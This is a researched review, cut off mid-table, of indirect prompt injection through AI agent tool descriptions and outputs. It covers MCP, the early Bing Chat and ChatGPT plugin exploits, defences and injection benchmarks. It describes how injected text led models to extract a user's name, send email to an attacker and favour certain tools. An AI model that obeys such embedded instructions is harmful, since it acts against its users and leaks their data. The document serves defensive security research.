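# Indirect prompt injection through tool descriptions and tool outputs: its history since 2023 and the gaps in threat modelling

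## How AI agents use tools, and how text can redirect them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools. A tool is software, such as a web search, an email account or a company database, that the model operates by writing a request in a fixed format. The application around the model runs the request and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step. An agent therefore reads a good deal of text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, and some of that text can redirect it. Security specialists call text prompt injection when it makes a language model follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend. In agents, this text can arrive in a tool's output, which is whatever the tool returns after a call, or in its description, which is the natural-language text the model reads to learn what the tool does and when to use it.

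### Instructions and data in one stream

A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. In a typical agent, that includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the results of any tool calls so far. The application joins these pieces into one sequence, which the model continues one token, or fragment of text, at a time. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that a model draws no distinction between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label the pieces and train a model to give some of them priority over others, but David C regards such measures as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not contain one.

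Older systems had a similar weakness. The American telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands into it. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that the problem lasted until a 1980s standard gave the control signals a separate channel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares the weakness in AI agents to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

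David C thinks the SQL comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. A programmer can write a parameterised query, which settles in advance which part is the command, and the database will then never execute a visitor's text. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks prompt injection will quite possibly never be fixed completely. He recommends that designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that can be talked into using them by somebody who lacks them.

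### Direct and indirect injection

NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user, who might type something that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal its system prompt. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who doesn't need to interact with the application but relies on what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change a document, web page or other material that the model will read while it works.

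David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has no account on the system and has only submitted a document, like every other applicant, but the model may treat the line as an instruction.

NIST points out that the victim of an indirect attack is often the user. A provider can suspend an account whose owner keeps trying to subvert the model, but suspending the recruiter's account would not stop the candidate. Tools also increase the harm an attack can do, because the attacker may be able to make the model send email or edit files rather than just write a bad summary. David C advises designers to assume that an attack could do as much harm as if the attacker had direct access to the same tools.

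### A weather tool, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that AI applications use to connect to outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement for the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The protocol divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on a company's computers elsewhere. A client is the part of the host that manages the connection to one server. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to a server for the error-tracking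 service Sentry, and another when it connects to a server for local files.

The specification's example, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), is a server with a tool that reports the weather. Before the user asks about the weather, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each tool. The weather tool's entry has a name (`get_weather`), a display title ("Weather Information Provider"), a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters the tool accepts. The schema has one required parameter, `location`, described as "City name or zip code". The specification already included the name, description and schema at launch (Model Context Protocol, 2024).

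The server's operator supplies all of this text. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) note in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the protocol does not restrict the length or content of a description. A server may also add annotations, which are hints such as "this tool only reads data". The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, because an operator can label a destructive tool as harmless.

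Next, the host collects the tools of every connected server into a single registry and makes it available to the model. How it does so depends on the model's provider. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that, for Claude, the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer has written. This puts the server operator's text alongside the developer's, in a part of the context that applications normally reserve for their most trusted instructions. From this point, a tool's description can influence the model even if nobody ever uses the tool. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed this out in *Jumping the line* (2025), one of several disclosures that spring about tool descriptions carrying instructions.

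The user may see very little of a tool's description. The specification recommends that applications make clear which tools they expose to the model, but a host could do that by showing only a list of titles. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, say that the description field is also invisible to most monitoring software.

The user now asks whether to take a coat in New York. The model matches the question to the tool's description and writes a call, which consists of the tool's name and the argument `location: New York`. Both the user's question and the operator's description shape what the model writes. The host intercepts the call and routes it through the client to the server as a `tools/call` request. The specification recommends that the host first show the user the arguments and let them refuse. It uses the word SHOULD, which in a technical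 standard marks a strong recommendation that implementers may depart from, whereas MUST marks a binding requirement.

The server replies with text giving a temperature of 72°F and partly cloudy skies, plus a field indicating that no error occurred. The host adds the reply to the conversation. For Claude, according to Anthropic, the reply goes in a new user message, inside a block labelled as a tool result. The model reads it and tells the user to bring a light jacket. The user always sees that answer, but the host decides whether to show the raw output. Error messages can also bring outside text into the context, because the specification encourages clients to pass them to the model so that it can correct its request and try again.

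The list of tools can also change later. In the example, the server marks its list as fresh for five minutes, after which the client should fetch it again. A server can also notify clients of a change, but only those that have asked for such notices, and the Model Context Protocol describes delivery as best effort. When a notice arrives, the host refreshes its registry and gives the model the new descriptions without involving the user. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, and that users frequently do not learn of the change.

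### How descriptions and outputs differ

An agent receives a tool's description, supplied by whoever runs the server, before it calls the tool. The output it gets back after the call may contain text from a third party, even when the server's operator is honest.

Suppose the weather service also returned storm reports submitted by the public. Anyone could then place a sentence in the context of every agent that asked about a particular town. The operator would have done nothing dishonest, and a security reviewer who read all of the server's code would find no injected text, because it would not exist until somebody submitted it. For this reason, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (March 2026) advised treating anything that a tool regards as external as a possible source of untrusted content.

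A description, by contrast, already exists when the tool is approved, so in principle somebody can read it first. That advantage lasts only until the operator changes the description. A harmful description also has a wider reach than a harmful output. If the host loads it at the start of each conversation, it is present even when the user asks about tax returns or source code, whereas the storm report enters the context only when the model looks up that town's weather.

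According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the model uses the tool description while it plans, the parameter descriptions in the schema while it fills in the arguments, and the output while it processes the result. A hostile server operator can write all three, but an outsider whose text reaches the model through an honest server can ordinarily write only the output, or part of it.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This restricts what a server can learn directly, but it does much less to restrict what the server's text can affect, because the host gathers everything into one context. The weather tool's description may sit next to an email tool's description there, and an instruction in the first could affect how the model uses the second.

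Some newer hosts depart from this sequence. The Model Context Protocol guidance for client developers describes "progressive discovery", in which the host withholds the full definitions and gives the model a tool to search for the ones it needs. In the guidance's example, this cuts the definitions in the context from about 150,000 tokens to about 2,000. The weather description would then stay out of the conversation about tax returns unless the search returned it, but the model would still read it before calling the tool. The guidance also describes hosts in which the model writes a short program to call several tools in a row. Intermediate outputs pass between the tools without entering the context, and the model reads only what the program prints. Both techniques exist mainly to save tokens. They also reduce the amount of outside text the model reads, but the remaining text still comes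 from the same people.

### A threat model for the weather tool

A threat model is a statement of what is protected, who might attack it, what they can control and which parts of the system are trusted. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, so it is a natural place for a check.

The assets at risk from the weather tool depend almost entirely on what else the agent can do. On its own, the tool endangers only the accuracy of a forecast and perhaps the user's location. The NSA gives the example of a trivial weather server that a developer sets up without restrictions and somebody later repurposes to handle sensitive information about the people or property at a location. Connecting other tools can raise the stakes in a similar way. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the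 combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out. An agent has all three if it can read a mailbox, send messages and use a weather tool that relays public reports. The maintainers conclude that risk is a property of the whole session and can't be judged from a single tool.

The example has two plausible attackers, a hostile operator and a stranger, who need separate treatment. The hostile operator below is based on the attacker that Shaikh and Montaruli define for their experiments. That attacker publishes a server that the victim installs, but cannot alter the system prompt, the user's messages, the agent software or the model. The stranger's case follows from the storm reports.

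| | Hostile server operator | Stranger who submits a storm report |
|---|---|---|
| Text the attacker controls | Description, schema and output | Part of the output |
| First chance to influence the model | When the host loads the description | When the model calls the tool for that town |
| Parts assumed trustworthy | User, host, model, other servers | The same, plus the weather server |
| Boundary the text crosses | From the server to the host | From the public to the server, then from the server to the host |

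The boundary between server and host appears in both columns, and the specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security there. The host can inspect text entering the context and calls leaving the model. It has little control between those two points because, as David C argues, the model maintains no boundary between one part of its context and another. The article therefore places the most emphasis on fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do, such as denying privileged tools to a model that is reading messages from strangers.

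The Model Context Protocol maintainers observed in March 2026 that most clients instead treat a server as trusted once the user installs it, and make no further distinctions. In the table's terms, installing the weather server moves its operator into the row of parts assumed trustworthy. The threat model then excludes a hostile operator by assumption, and the storm reports are trusted because the operator is.

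## 2023: hidden instructions in web pages, email and plugins

Prompt injection got its name before most language models had any tools. On 11 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoned a translation because the text to be translated contained instructions to do something else. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack the next day and classed it as a security exploit. He attributed it to developers' code, which joined a fixed instruction and the user's text into one string, and compared it to SQL injection, as NIST later did. He hoped that OpenAI would accept the instruction and the data as separate parameters. According to an update to the post, one GPT-3 model already did so and still obeyed instructions placed in the data.

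The name implied that the attacker was the user. In a post five days later, Willison described the target as a system "subverted by a user injecting malicious input". That fitted the incidents of the time. When a recruitment company launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, people quickly found that they could make it say almost anything, including a threat to overthrow the president. This embarrassed the company, but the bot had no access to anyone's email and could only reply. Willison (2023) wrote in *Prompt injection* the following April that tricking an application isn't a crisis if it shows its output only to the person who sent the text.

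### Instructions in retrieved text

In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues coined the term indirect prompt injection and dropped the assumption that the attacker is the user. Search chatbots and email assistants fetch text on the user's behalf and pass it to the model along with the rest of its input. The researchers argued that this blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing untrusted text to executing arbitrary code. Because the model also decides when to call other software and what to send it, injected text can influence those calls too.

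Filters at the time checked what users typed. Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, ended the session when a user entered a known jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety rules). Greshake and colleagues found that it followed the same kind of text when the text was on a web page it read.

They divided the ways of delivering an injection into four groups:

- Passive methods wait for the application to retrieve the text, from a website, a social media post, a code repository or a company's documentation.
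- Active methods send the text to the model, for instance in an email that an assistant will process.
- User-driven methods trick people into pasting the text in themselves.
- Hidden methods disguise the text, or use a short injection to make the model fetch a longer one.

The revised version of May 2023 tested these ideas on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It also tested them on synthetic applications, which were chat programs that the researchers built on OpenAI's models. These had mock tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. Every mock tool returned prepared content, so the model could not affect a real system.

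| Harm | What the researchers got the model to do | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coax out the user's real name and pass it on through a link | Bing Chat and a synthetic application |
| Fraud | Announce a fake prize in order to obtain account details | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommend harmful links | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Email the injected text to the user's contacts | Synthetic application |
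| Intrusion | Take new orders from an attacker's server, or save the injection and reload it in a later session | Synthetic application |
| Intrusion | Suggest code influenced by a comment in an imported package | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | Misreport search results, suppress a newspaper or deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Availability | Stall, fall silent or search with corrupted queries | Bing Chat |

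Nearly all the attacks demonstrated on Bing Chat worked by misleading the user. In one session the researchers, playing the user, asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then made small talk about plans and work until it learned that the user was a journalist. Once it had the user's name, it offered a link containing that name. The injected text contained a goal and an instruction to be discreet, but no suggested tactics or topics. The researchers concluded that an attacker might only need to state a goal and leave the method to the model.

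Only the synthetic rows include harms in which a model acts on the user's accounts, such as by sending email. Greshake and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, the products closest to their mock tools.

Even the Bing Chat results involved a partly artificial set-up. To avoid exposing other people, the team put the injections in files on their own computers instead of on the public web. They opened the files in Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing Chat could read the current page from a sidebar. This is a realistic attack by a website's owner, but it does not show an injection arriving through search. That did happen in a harmless case from the same months. According to Willison, the professor Mark Riedl added a line of white text on a white background to his academic web page, and Bing then described him as an expert on time travel.

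The injection against Copilot worked in small examples but became much less effective inside larger programs. The researchers could not say how feasible it would be in practice because the rules Copilot uses to select code for its context were secret. Anyone who can get a programmer to import a package can already run code on that programmer's machine, but this kind of attack created a new difficulty because only a person reading the package could spot it.

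The paper gives no success rates. Greshake and colleagues explained that measuring them in a live conversation would mean repeating each attack with different wordings and topics, and checking how often users' questions triggered it and whether the manipulation lasted. They left that for later work, but noted that their injections often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. This is good evidence that the attacks took little skill, but it doesn't show how often Bing Chat obeyed hidden instructions or whether GPT-4 resisted them better than its predecessors.

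The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft but considered it unclear whether the findings counted as a new vulnerability, because it was already well known that prompts could steer a language model.

### Plugins connect the model to private accounts

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Third parties wrote most of the plugins, which linked the chatbot to outside services such as travel agents and shops. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of users. *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (Losey, 2023) dates the start of the public release to 12 May.

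The first public demonstrations followed within days. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described one in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He used a video whose transcript ended with instructions to the model. When ChatGPT fetched the transcript through a plugin, it output a message that the injection had succeeded and began writing jokes. Willison (2023) linked to the post on 15 May, describing the attack as the first injection against a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild.

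Four days later he linked to a more serious one, described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page through a browsing plugin. Text on the page led the model to call a second plugin, made by the automation company Zapier, which the user had authorised to read their mail. ChatGPT then summarised an email and sent the summary to the attacker in a web request, with no further action from the user. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison (2023) called it the first working example he had seen of an injection stealing private data through plugins. In April he had described a similar combination, in which an email arriving through one plugin would trigger a database query through another, and said that the growing variety of plugin combinations worried him most.

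Rehberger's demonstration closed much of the gap that Greshake and colleagues had left, because it used a live product and real access to a mailbox. Like them, he showed that the attack could work but did not measure how often it succeeded.

The repairs came one plugin at a time. Zapier added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in, which mattered because injected text could have told ChatGPT to follow an ordinary confirmation link in the chat. OpenAI withdrew another plugin, Chat with Code, after a user reported that ChatGPT had opened a GitHub issue, apparently by accident. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* reports that the plugin had broken OpenAI's rule that such actions need the user's confirmation, and that other plugins remained vulnerable. Rehberger also asked for a threat model for plugins, writing that developers had little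 or no guidance on which threats they had to deal with and which ChatGPT would handle.

### The description written for the model

In all of these demonstrations, the injected text came from a tool's output. Greshake and colleagues also put a description of each tool in the opening prompt of their synthetic applications, but they wrote those descriptions themselves and did not list them as a way to deliver injections. With plugins, outside companies wrote the tool descriptions.

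Each plugin had a manifest, a short file containing one description for people and another, `description_for_model`, for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, the model received the documentation of every plugin the user had enabled as part of the conversation. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, a developer quoted documentation that called the message containing the description "invisible to end users". The weather tool's description reaches a model through MCP in much the same way.

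OpenAI knew that a plugin's developer might be the attacker. In its announcement, it reported that red teamers had found ways for plugins released without safeguards to carry out "sophisticated prompt injection". Its policy, which developers quoted in the forum thread *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*, banned deceptive or unnecessary instructions in manifests, function descriptions and plugin responses. It specifically banned telling the model to avoid other plugins and trying to "steer or set model behavior".

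The developers in the thread could not agree on what the rule allowed. Several said that their plugins did not work properly without some guidance to the model. One had noticed that every response from Expedia's travel plugin, which OpenAI had approved, included directions on how ChatGPT should present the results and an order not to mention competitors. Chase W. Norton, another developer, replied that a plugin should make its functions available and let ChatGPT decide how to use them. The rule was hard to interpret because a tool description exists to influence the model. Even a sentence explaining when to use a tool is a kind of instruction, so a reviewer cannot simply reject every description that contains one. OpenAI has since retired plugins, but in its current developer guide, *Optimize Metadata*, it still advises developers to begin a tool's description with "Use this when".

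Developers also disagreed about how much a description could influence the model. In *How are the ai-plugin.json and OpenAPI spec converted*, one wondered whether it could shape a whole session, and hoped so because that would save pasting in the same prompt every time. In *Can you put instructions in the plugin manifest?*, another reported that the manifest did not seem to control the model's behaviour at all.

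In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) listed the attacks that plugins, users and the platform could mount against one another, then looked for existing plugins capable of carrying them out. Between 6 June and 31 July 2023 they read the manifests and technical specifications of 268 plugins, plus a few later ones, and installed those that looked suspicious.

One entry in their list is "Inject malicious description", in which a plugin's developer adds instructions to the description to take control of the session. The developer could get the description in front of the model by persuading users to install an unvetted plugin, getting a malicious one into the official store, or changing the description after the store had accepted it. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but developers kept the files on their own servers, where they could still edit them.

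The evidence for this entry came from AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product listings for Amazon. Its description told ChatGPT to reply in English, probably because the developer wanted the listings to be in English. ChatGPT normally answered in the language of the question, but when the researchers enabled AMZPRO, it answered only in English for the rest of the session, even though they never used the plugin. The case showed that a tool's description could affect a conversation in which nobody called the tool, almost two years before Trail of Bits made the same point about MCP.

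The study also found plugin descriptions that diverted requests from other plugins. Expedia's description included an instruction to use its plugin for all travel questions. When the researchers enabled it alongside two competing travel plugins and asked about travel, ChatGPT used Expedia's plugin without asking which they preferred. Lexi Shopper, a shopping plugin, mentioned Amazon in its description and received requests about Amazon even when the user had asked for no third-party service. In another test, the researchers asked to buy from the shop Tira, and ChatGPT sent the request to a different company's plugin that also sold Tira's products.

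Iqbal and colleagues counted 12 plugins that could take another plugin's requests, 14 that could take over a topic, and six that could hijack the session through a description or a response. These counts don't imply that the developers meant harm. The team attacked nobody and decided not to submit a malicious plugin to the store because it might harm real users.

The researchers told OpenAI about the issues before publishing. OpenAI thanked them but decided that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed, and recommended that platforms host plugin code themselves so they can review every update, and run each plugin in isolation instead of putting them all in the same conversation.

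By the end of 2023, researchers had described most of what people later called tool poisoning. They had recognised that a tool's description could carry hostile instructions, warned that a developer could change it after approval, and seen ordinary descriptions influence sessions and divert requests. None of these studies tested whether a hostile description could make a model steal data. Tool shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another, had appeared only in part. The descriptions in the study affected which plugin ChatGPT chose. Iqbal and colleagues considered a plugin that tampers with the data going to another plugin, but in their example it does so through its response rather than its description.

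### Remedies, and what became of them

Within days of naming prompt injection, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he could not reliably stop it. By April 2023 he had given up on most of the popular suggestions, including surrounding untrusted text with special characters, putting the developer's instructions in a system prompt and asking another model to detect attacks. He wrote that plenty of filters worked 95% of the time, but that an attacker would look for the other 5%. He also added a note to his original post saying that separate parameters for instructions and data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with current language models.

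Greshake and colleagues were also pessimistic about defences, and thought that training models to resist attacks resembled a game of whack-a-mole. If a model were used to screen retrieved text, one capable enough to recognise a disguised instruction might also obey it, while a simpler one might miss it. Rehberger's slides for the Chaos Communication Congress that December, *37C3 New Important Instructions*, listed filtering, a second model as a checker, minimal privileges and limits on the length of untrusted text as mitigations, but said that there was no deterministic solution and might never be one. The slides also referred to the first OWASP list of risks for language-model applications.

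In mid-April, Willison suggested showing users the full text that the model was reading and asking for confirmation before risky actions. He soon had doubts about confirmation. He argued in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that an assistant is supposed to remove tedious work, and that users who have to approve everything will learn to click "OK" as fast as they can. The MCP specification still recommends confirmation, among other measures.

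The same post proposed a design that would not depend on the model recognising an attack. It uses two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are as follows:

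1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a label, `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model writes a reply containing only the label `$VAR2`, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the reply.

An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that can act. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build, would make assistants less useful, and would fail if a single mistake let untrusted text reach the privileged model. He did not consider tool descriptions, which the privileged model has to read to use the tools. A hostile description would therefore go straight to the model the design is meant to protect.

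Willison's two-model scheme lasted longer than his verdict suggested. In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system that builds on the scheme and, as Willison acknowledged, repairs a flaw in it. Hidden text could still change the contents of a label, such as the address an email should go to. CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program and checks where the data in each step comes from and where it may go. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) includes the two-model scheme among its recommended designs. It also argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences rely on current language models, so its designs limit what an agent can do.

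## 2024: tool outputs become the standard test case

The demonstrations of 2023 showed that hidden text could redirect an agent, but they did not show how often it did so, which models resisted best or whether any defence helped. Answering those questions takes a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule. Two benchmarks from the first half of 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, became reference points for later researchers. In both, the attacker writes part of a tool's output, while the people who built the benchmark supply the tool descriptions.

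### InjecAgent

For *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) began with 330 simulated tools defined by other researchers, covering office work, finance, home devices and other areas. They searched the list by hand for tools that return text an outsider can edit, and found 17. For each one, GPT-4 drafted a plausible user request and a template for the tool's reply, with a gap for the attacker's text. In one case, the user asks a health app for reviews of a dentist. Anyone can write a review, so the gap is in the body of the review, not in the fields for the reviewer's name or star rating.

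The team also produced 62 attacker instructions. Thirty would harm the user directly, for instance by transferring money or unlocking the front door. The other 32 would make the agent find private data and email it to the attacker. About 30% of GPT-4's drafts left out a detail that the harmful tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of bitcoin. The researchers added the missing details, because an agent that stopped to ask for them would have seemed more resistant to attack than it was. Combining every request with every attacker instruction gave 1,054 test cases.

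Each test starts as if the agent had already called the right tool, and gives it the prepared reply. A direct attack succeeds if the agent next calls the harmful tool. A data theft succeeds only if the agent both retrieves the data, which GPT-4 makes up, and sends it. The researchers discarded unusable outputs, such as those in the wrong format, and calculated the attack success rate from the rest.

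The study tested 30 agents. Most were general-purpose models prompted to alternate between reasoning and tool calls and to avoid harmful actions. Two were models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to call tools. Each agent received the attacker's instructions twice, once on their own and once after a stock phrase demanding obedience.

| Agent | Instruction alone | With the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 86.9% | 88.2% |
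| GPT-4, prompted | 23.6% | 47.0% |
| Claude 2, prompted | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 3.8% | 8.4% |

These models are long out of date, but two of the comparisons are still informative. Fine-tuned GPT-4 followed injected instructions far less often than prompted GPT-4. This suggests that how a developer turns a model into an agent can matter as much as the choice of model, although two fine-tuned agents are weak evidence. Claude 2 followed injected instructions less often when the attacker was more insistent, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that the stock phrase alerted it to the attack.

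They also found that success depended more on the user's request, which determined the tool and field that delivered the text, than on what the attacker asked for. Attacks succeeded more often in fields that can hold almost anything, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones such as the name of a calendar event. The researchers attribute this to instructions blending in more easily among free text.

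The tests were simpler than real attacks in some ways. The placeholder in each template contained only the attacker's instruction, whereas a real attacker might hide it in a plausible review. Each test also covered only a single exchange between user and agent.

### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticised InjecAgent for giving the model one piece of hostile data without testing whether it could plan and finish the user's task. In the AgentDojo benchmark, released in June, the agent carries out the whole task in one of four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. Together, the settings have 74 tools that read and change stored data, so the emails the agent sends and the payments it makes are saved.

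There are 97 user tasks, which require up to 18 tool calls, and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each goal with every user task in the same setting produces 629 security tests. The attacker's text appears only in places that a third party could plausibly control, such as an incoming email or a web page, and that the agent will read while doing the user's task.

Ordinary program code checks the simulated accounts to determine whether an attack has worked, for example by testing whether money has moved. The researchers chose not to use another language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They report how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met.

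| Model | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 52% | 11% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63% | 54% | 29% |
| Command R+ | 25% | 25% | 1% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's goal even after it starts following the injected instructions. Command R+'s 1% is therefore poor evidence of security, because the model completed only a quarter of its users' tasks. Claude 3 Opus is a better example of resistance, since it was about as useful as GPT-4o and carried out the attacker's goal less than a quarter as often.

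Success rates also varied widely around the averages. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker controlled a large share of what the tools returned. One travel goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal details, never succeeded, and GPT-4o often did only one of the two. Wording also made a large difference. InjecAgent's stock phrase succeeded against GPT-4o in about 6% of cases, while the team's own wording succeeded in roughly half. A success rate therefore depends on the attack as much as the model, and a low one may only mean that the attack was weak.

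AgentDojo's creators designed it so that others could add attacks and defences, and it was still in use in 2026. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used the benchmark to compare 13 models from six providers.

Later researchers mostly criticise the scope of these benchmarks. Shaikh and Montaruli note that the benchmarks test agents in general and don't account for the particular structure of MCP. They add that none tests whether the agent framework, the software library between the protocol and the model, contributes to the defence. In their list of 25 kinds of attack on MCP systems, they credit AgentDojo as prior work for only one, injection through a tool's result.

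### An outside attacker and honest tools

The attacker in both benchmarks is like the stranger who submits a storm report in the weather example. Zhan and colleagues define the threat as outsiders inserting text into content that the agent retrieves, and Debenedetti and colleagues place it in third-party data that the tools process. Both designs depend on tool definitions being honest, though neither team says so outright. AgentDojo puts the documentation for every tool in a setting into the agent's prompt, and the attacker cannot change it.

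One defence tested in AgentDojo, the tool filter, treats the list of tools as trusted. It asks the model to choose the tools it will need before it starts work, and removes the rest. An agent summarising emails might keep the tool for reading mail and lose the one for sending it. According to the researchers, the model makes this choice before it observes any untrusted data, yet it has already read the list of tools by then. The filter cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%, the best result of any defence in the study. It could not help in the 17% of tests where the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

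This assumption was reasonable for a company that builds an assistant around its own email system, because its staff write the tool descriptions. It did not fit ChatGPT's plugins, whose descriptions came from outside developers.

### Attackers who bring their own tools

Some work from 2024 did let the attacker write a tool description. The clearest case is *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024), which appeared in the same month as AgentDojo and shares two authors with it. The paper studies people who want a model to favour their product over a competitor's. In part of the study, the attacker owns a plugin and writes its documentation. The researchers created functions described as fetching news or flight schedules, altered the description of one, and recorded which function GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus called.

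The altered description made a plugin up to 7.2 times more likely to be chosen than a comparable rival. In some cases its share of selections rose from zero to over 90%. The description needed wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors, rather than mild praise, but it did not need an instruction to choose the plugin. Nestaas and colleagues recognised that a defence that looks for instructions could therefore miss the attack. When several plugins used the technique at once, they were selected less often overall, although each still had an incentive to use it.

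The experiment measured the behaviour that Iqbal and colleagues had observed in Expedia's plugin, but its subject was competition for traffic. The attacker wanted the model to call a tool, and did not use the description to make the model steal files or misuse another tool.

In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, published in October, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) departed only partly from the usual assumption. They criticised InjecAgent and AgentDojo for covering only indirect injection and a small number of scenarios. Their attacker can add tools to the agent's toolkit, for instance through a public marketplace, and the benchmark includes 400 attack tools alongside 20 ordinary ones. Each attack tool's description states what the tool does, sometimes quite openly, as with one that wipes data beyond recovery. The instruction to use the tool comes separately, through the user's prompt, another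 tool's output, the agent's stored memory or the system prompt.

In one example, an agent acting as a system administrator calls a legitimate monitoring tool. The attacker has added an instruction to export the company's financial reports to that tool's output, and the agent obeys by calling the attacker's export tool. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agent chose the export tool because its description most closely matched the instruction. The description thus helped the agent find the attacker's tool after the monitoring tool's output had delivered the instruction.

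Instructions in tool outputs succeeded 27.6% of the time on average across 13 models, and 62.5% of the time against GPT-4o. Instructions added to the user's prompt succeeded 72.7% of the time on average. As in AgentDojo, some of the low attack success rates reflect the agents' incompetence. Without any attack, the agents completed an average of only 29% of their tasks, and the one built on Mixtral 8x7B completed none.

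In December, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Allies to Adversaries*, described an attacker who publishes tools on an open platform. An agent with access to thousands of tools uses a search program, called a retriever, to find those that suit the user's request. The attack therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. The retriever must select the attacker's tool, so its description has to resemble the requests the attacker is interested in.
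2. The model must decide to call it.
3. The tool's output must change what the model does next.

The simplest of their attacks does not need the third condition, because it steals the user's request when the agent passes that request to the tool. It captured between 14% and 92% of test requests, depending on the model, the retriever and the topic. Their other attacks use the tool's output, for example to claim that rival tools are not working. The main results are for an attacker who knows the inner workings of the retriever, and the later attacks generally succeeded less often without that knowledge. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a platform with strict vetting would be harder to attack. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (April 2025) continued this line of work.

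| Work | Author of the descriptions | Where the attacker's message sits | What counts as success |
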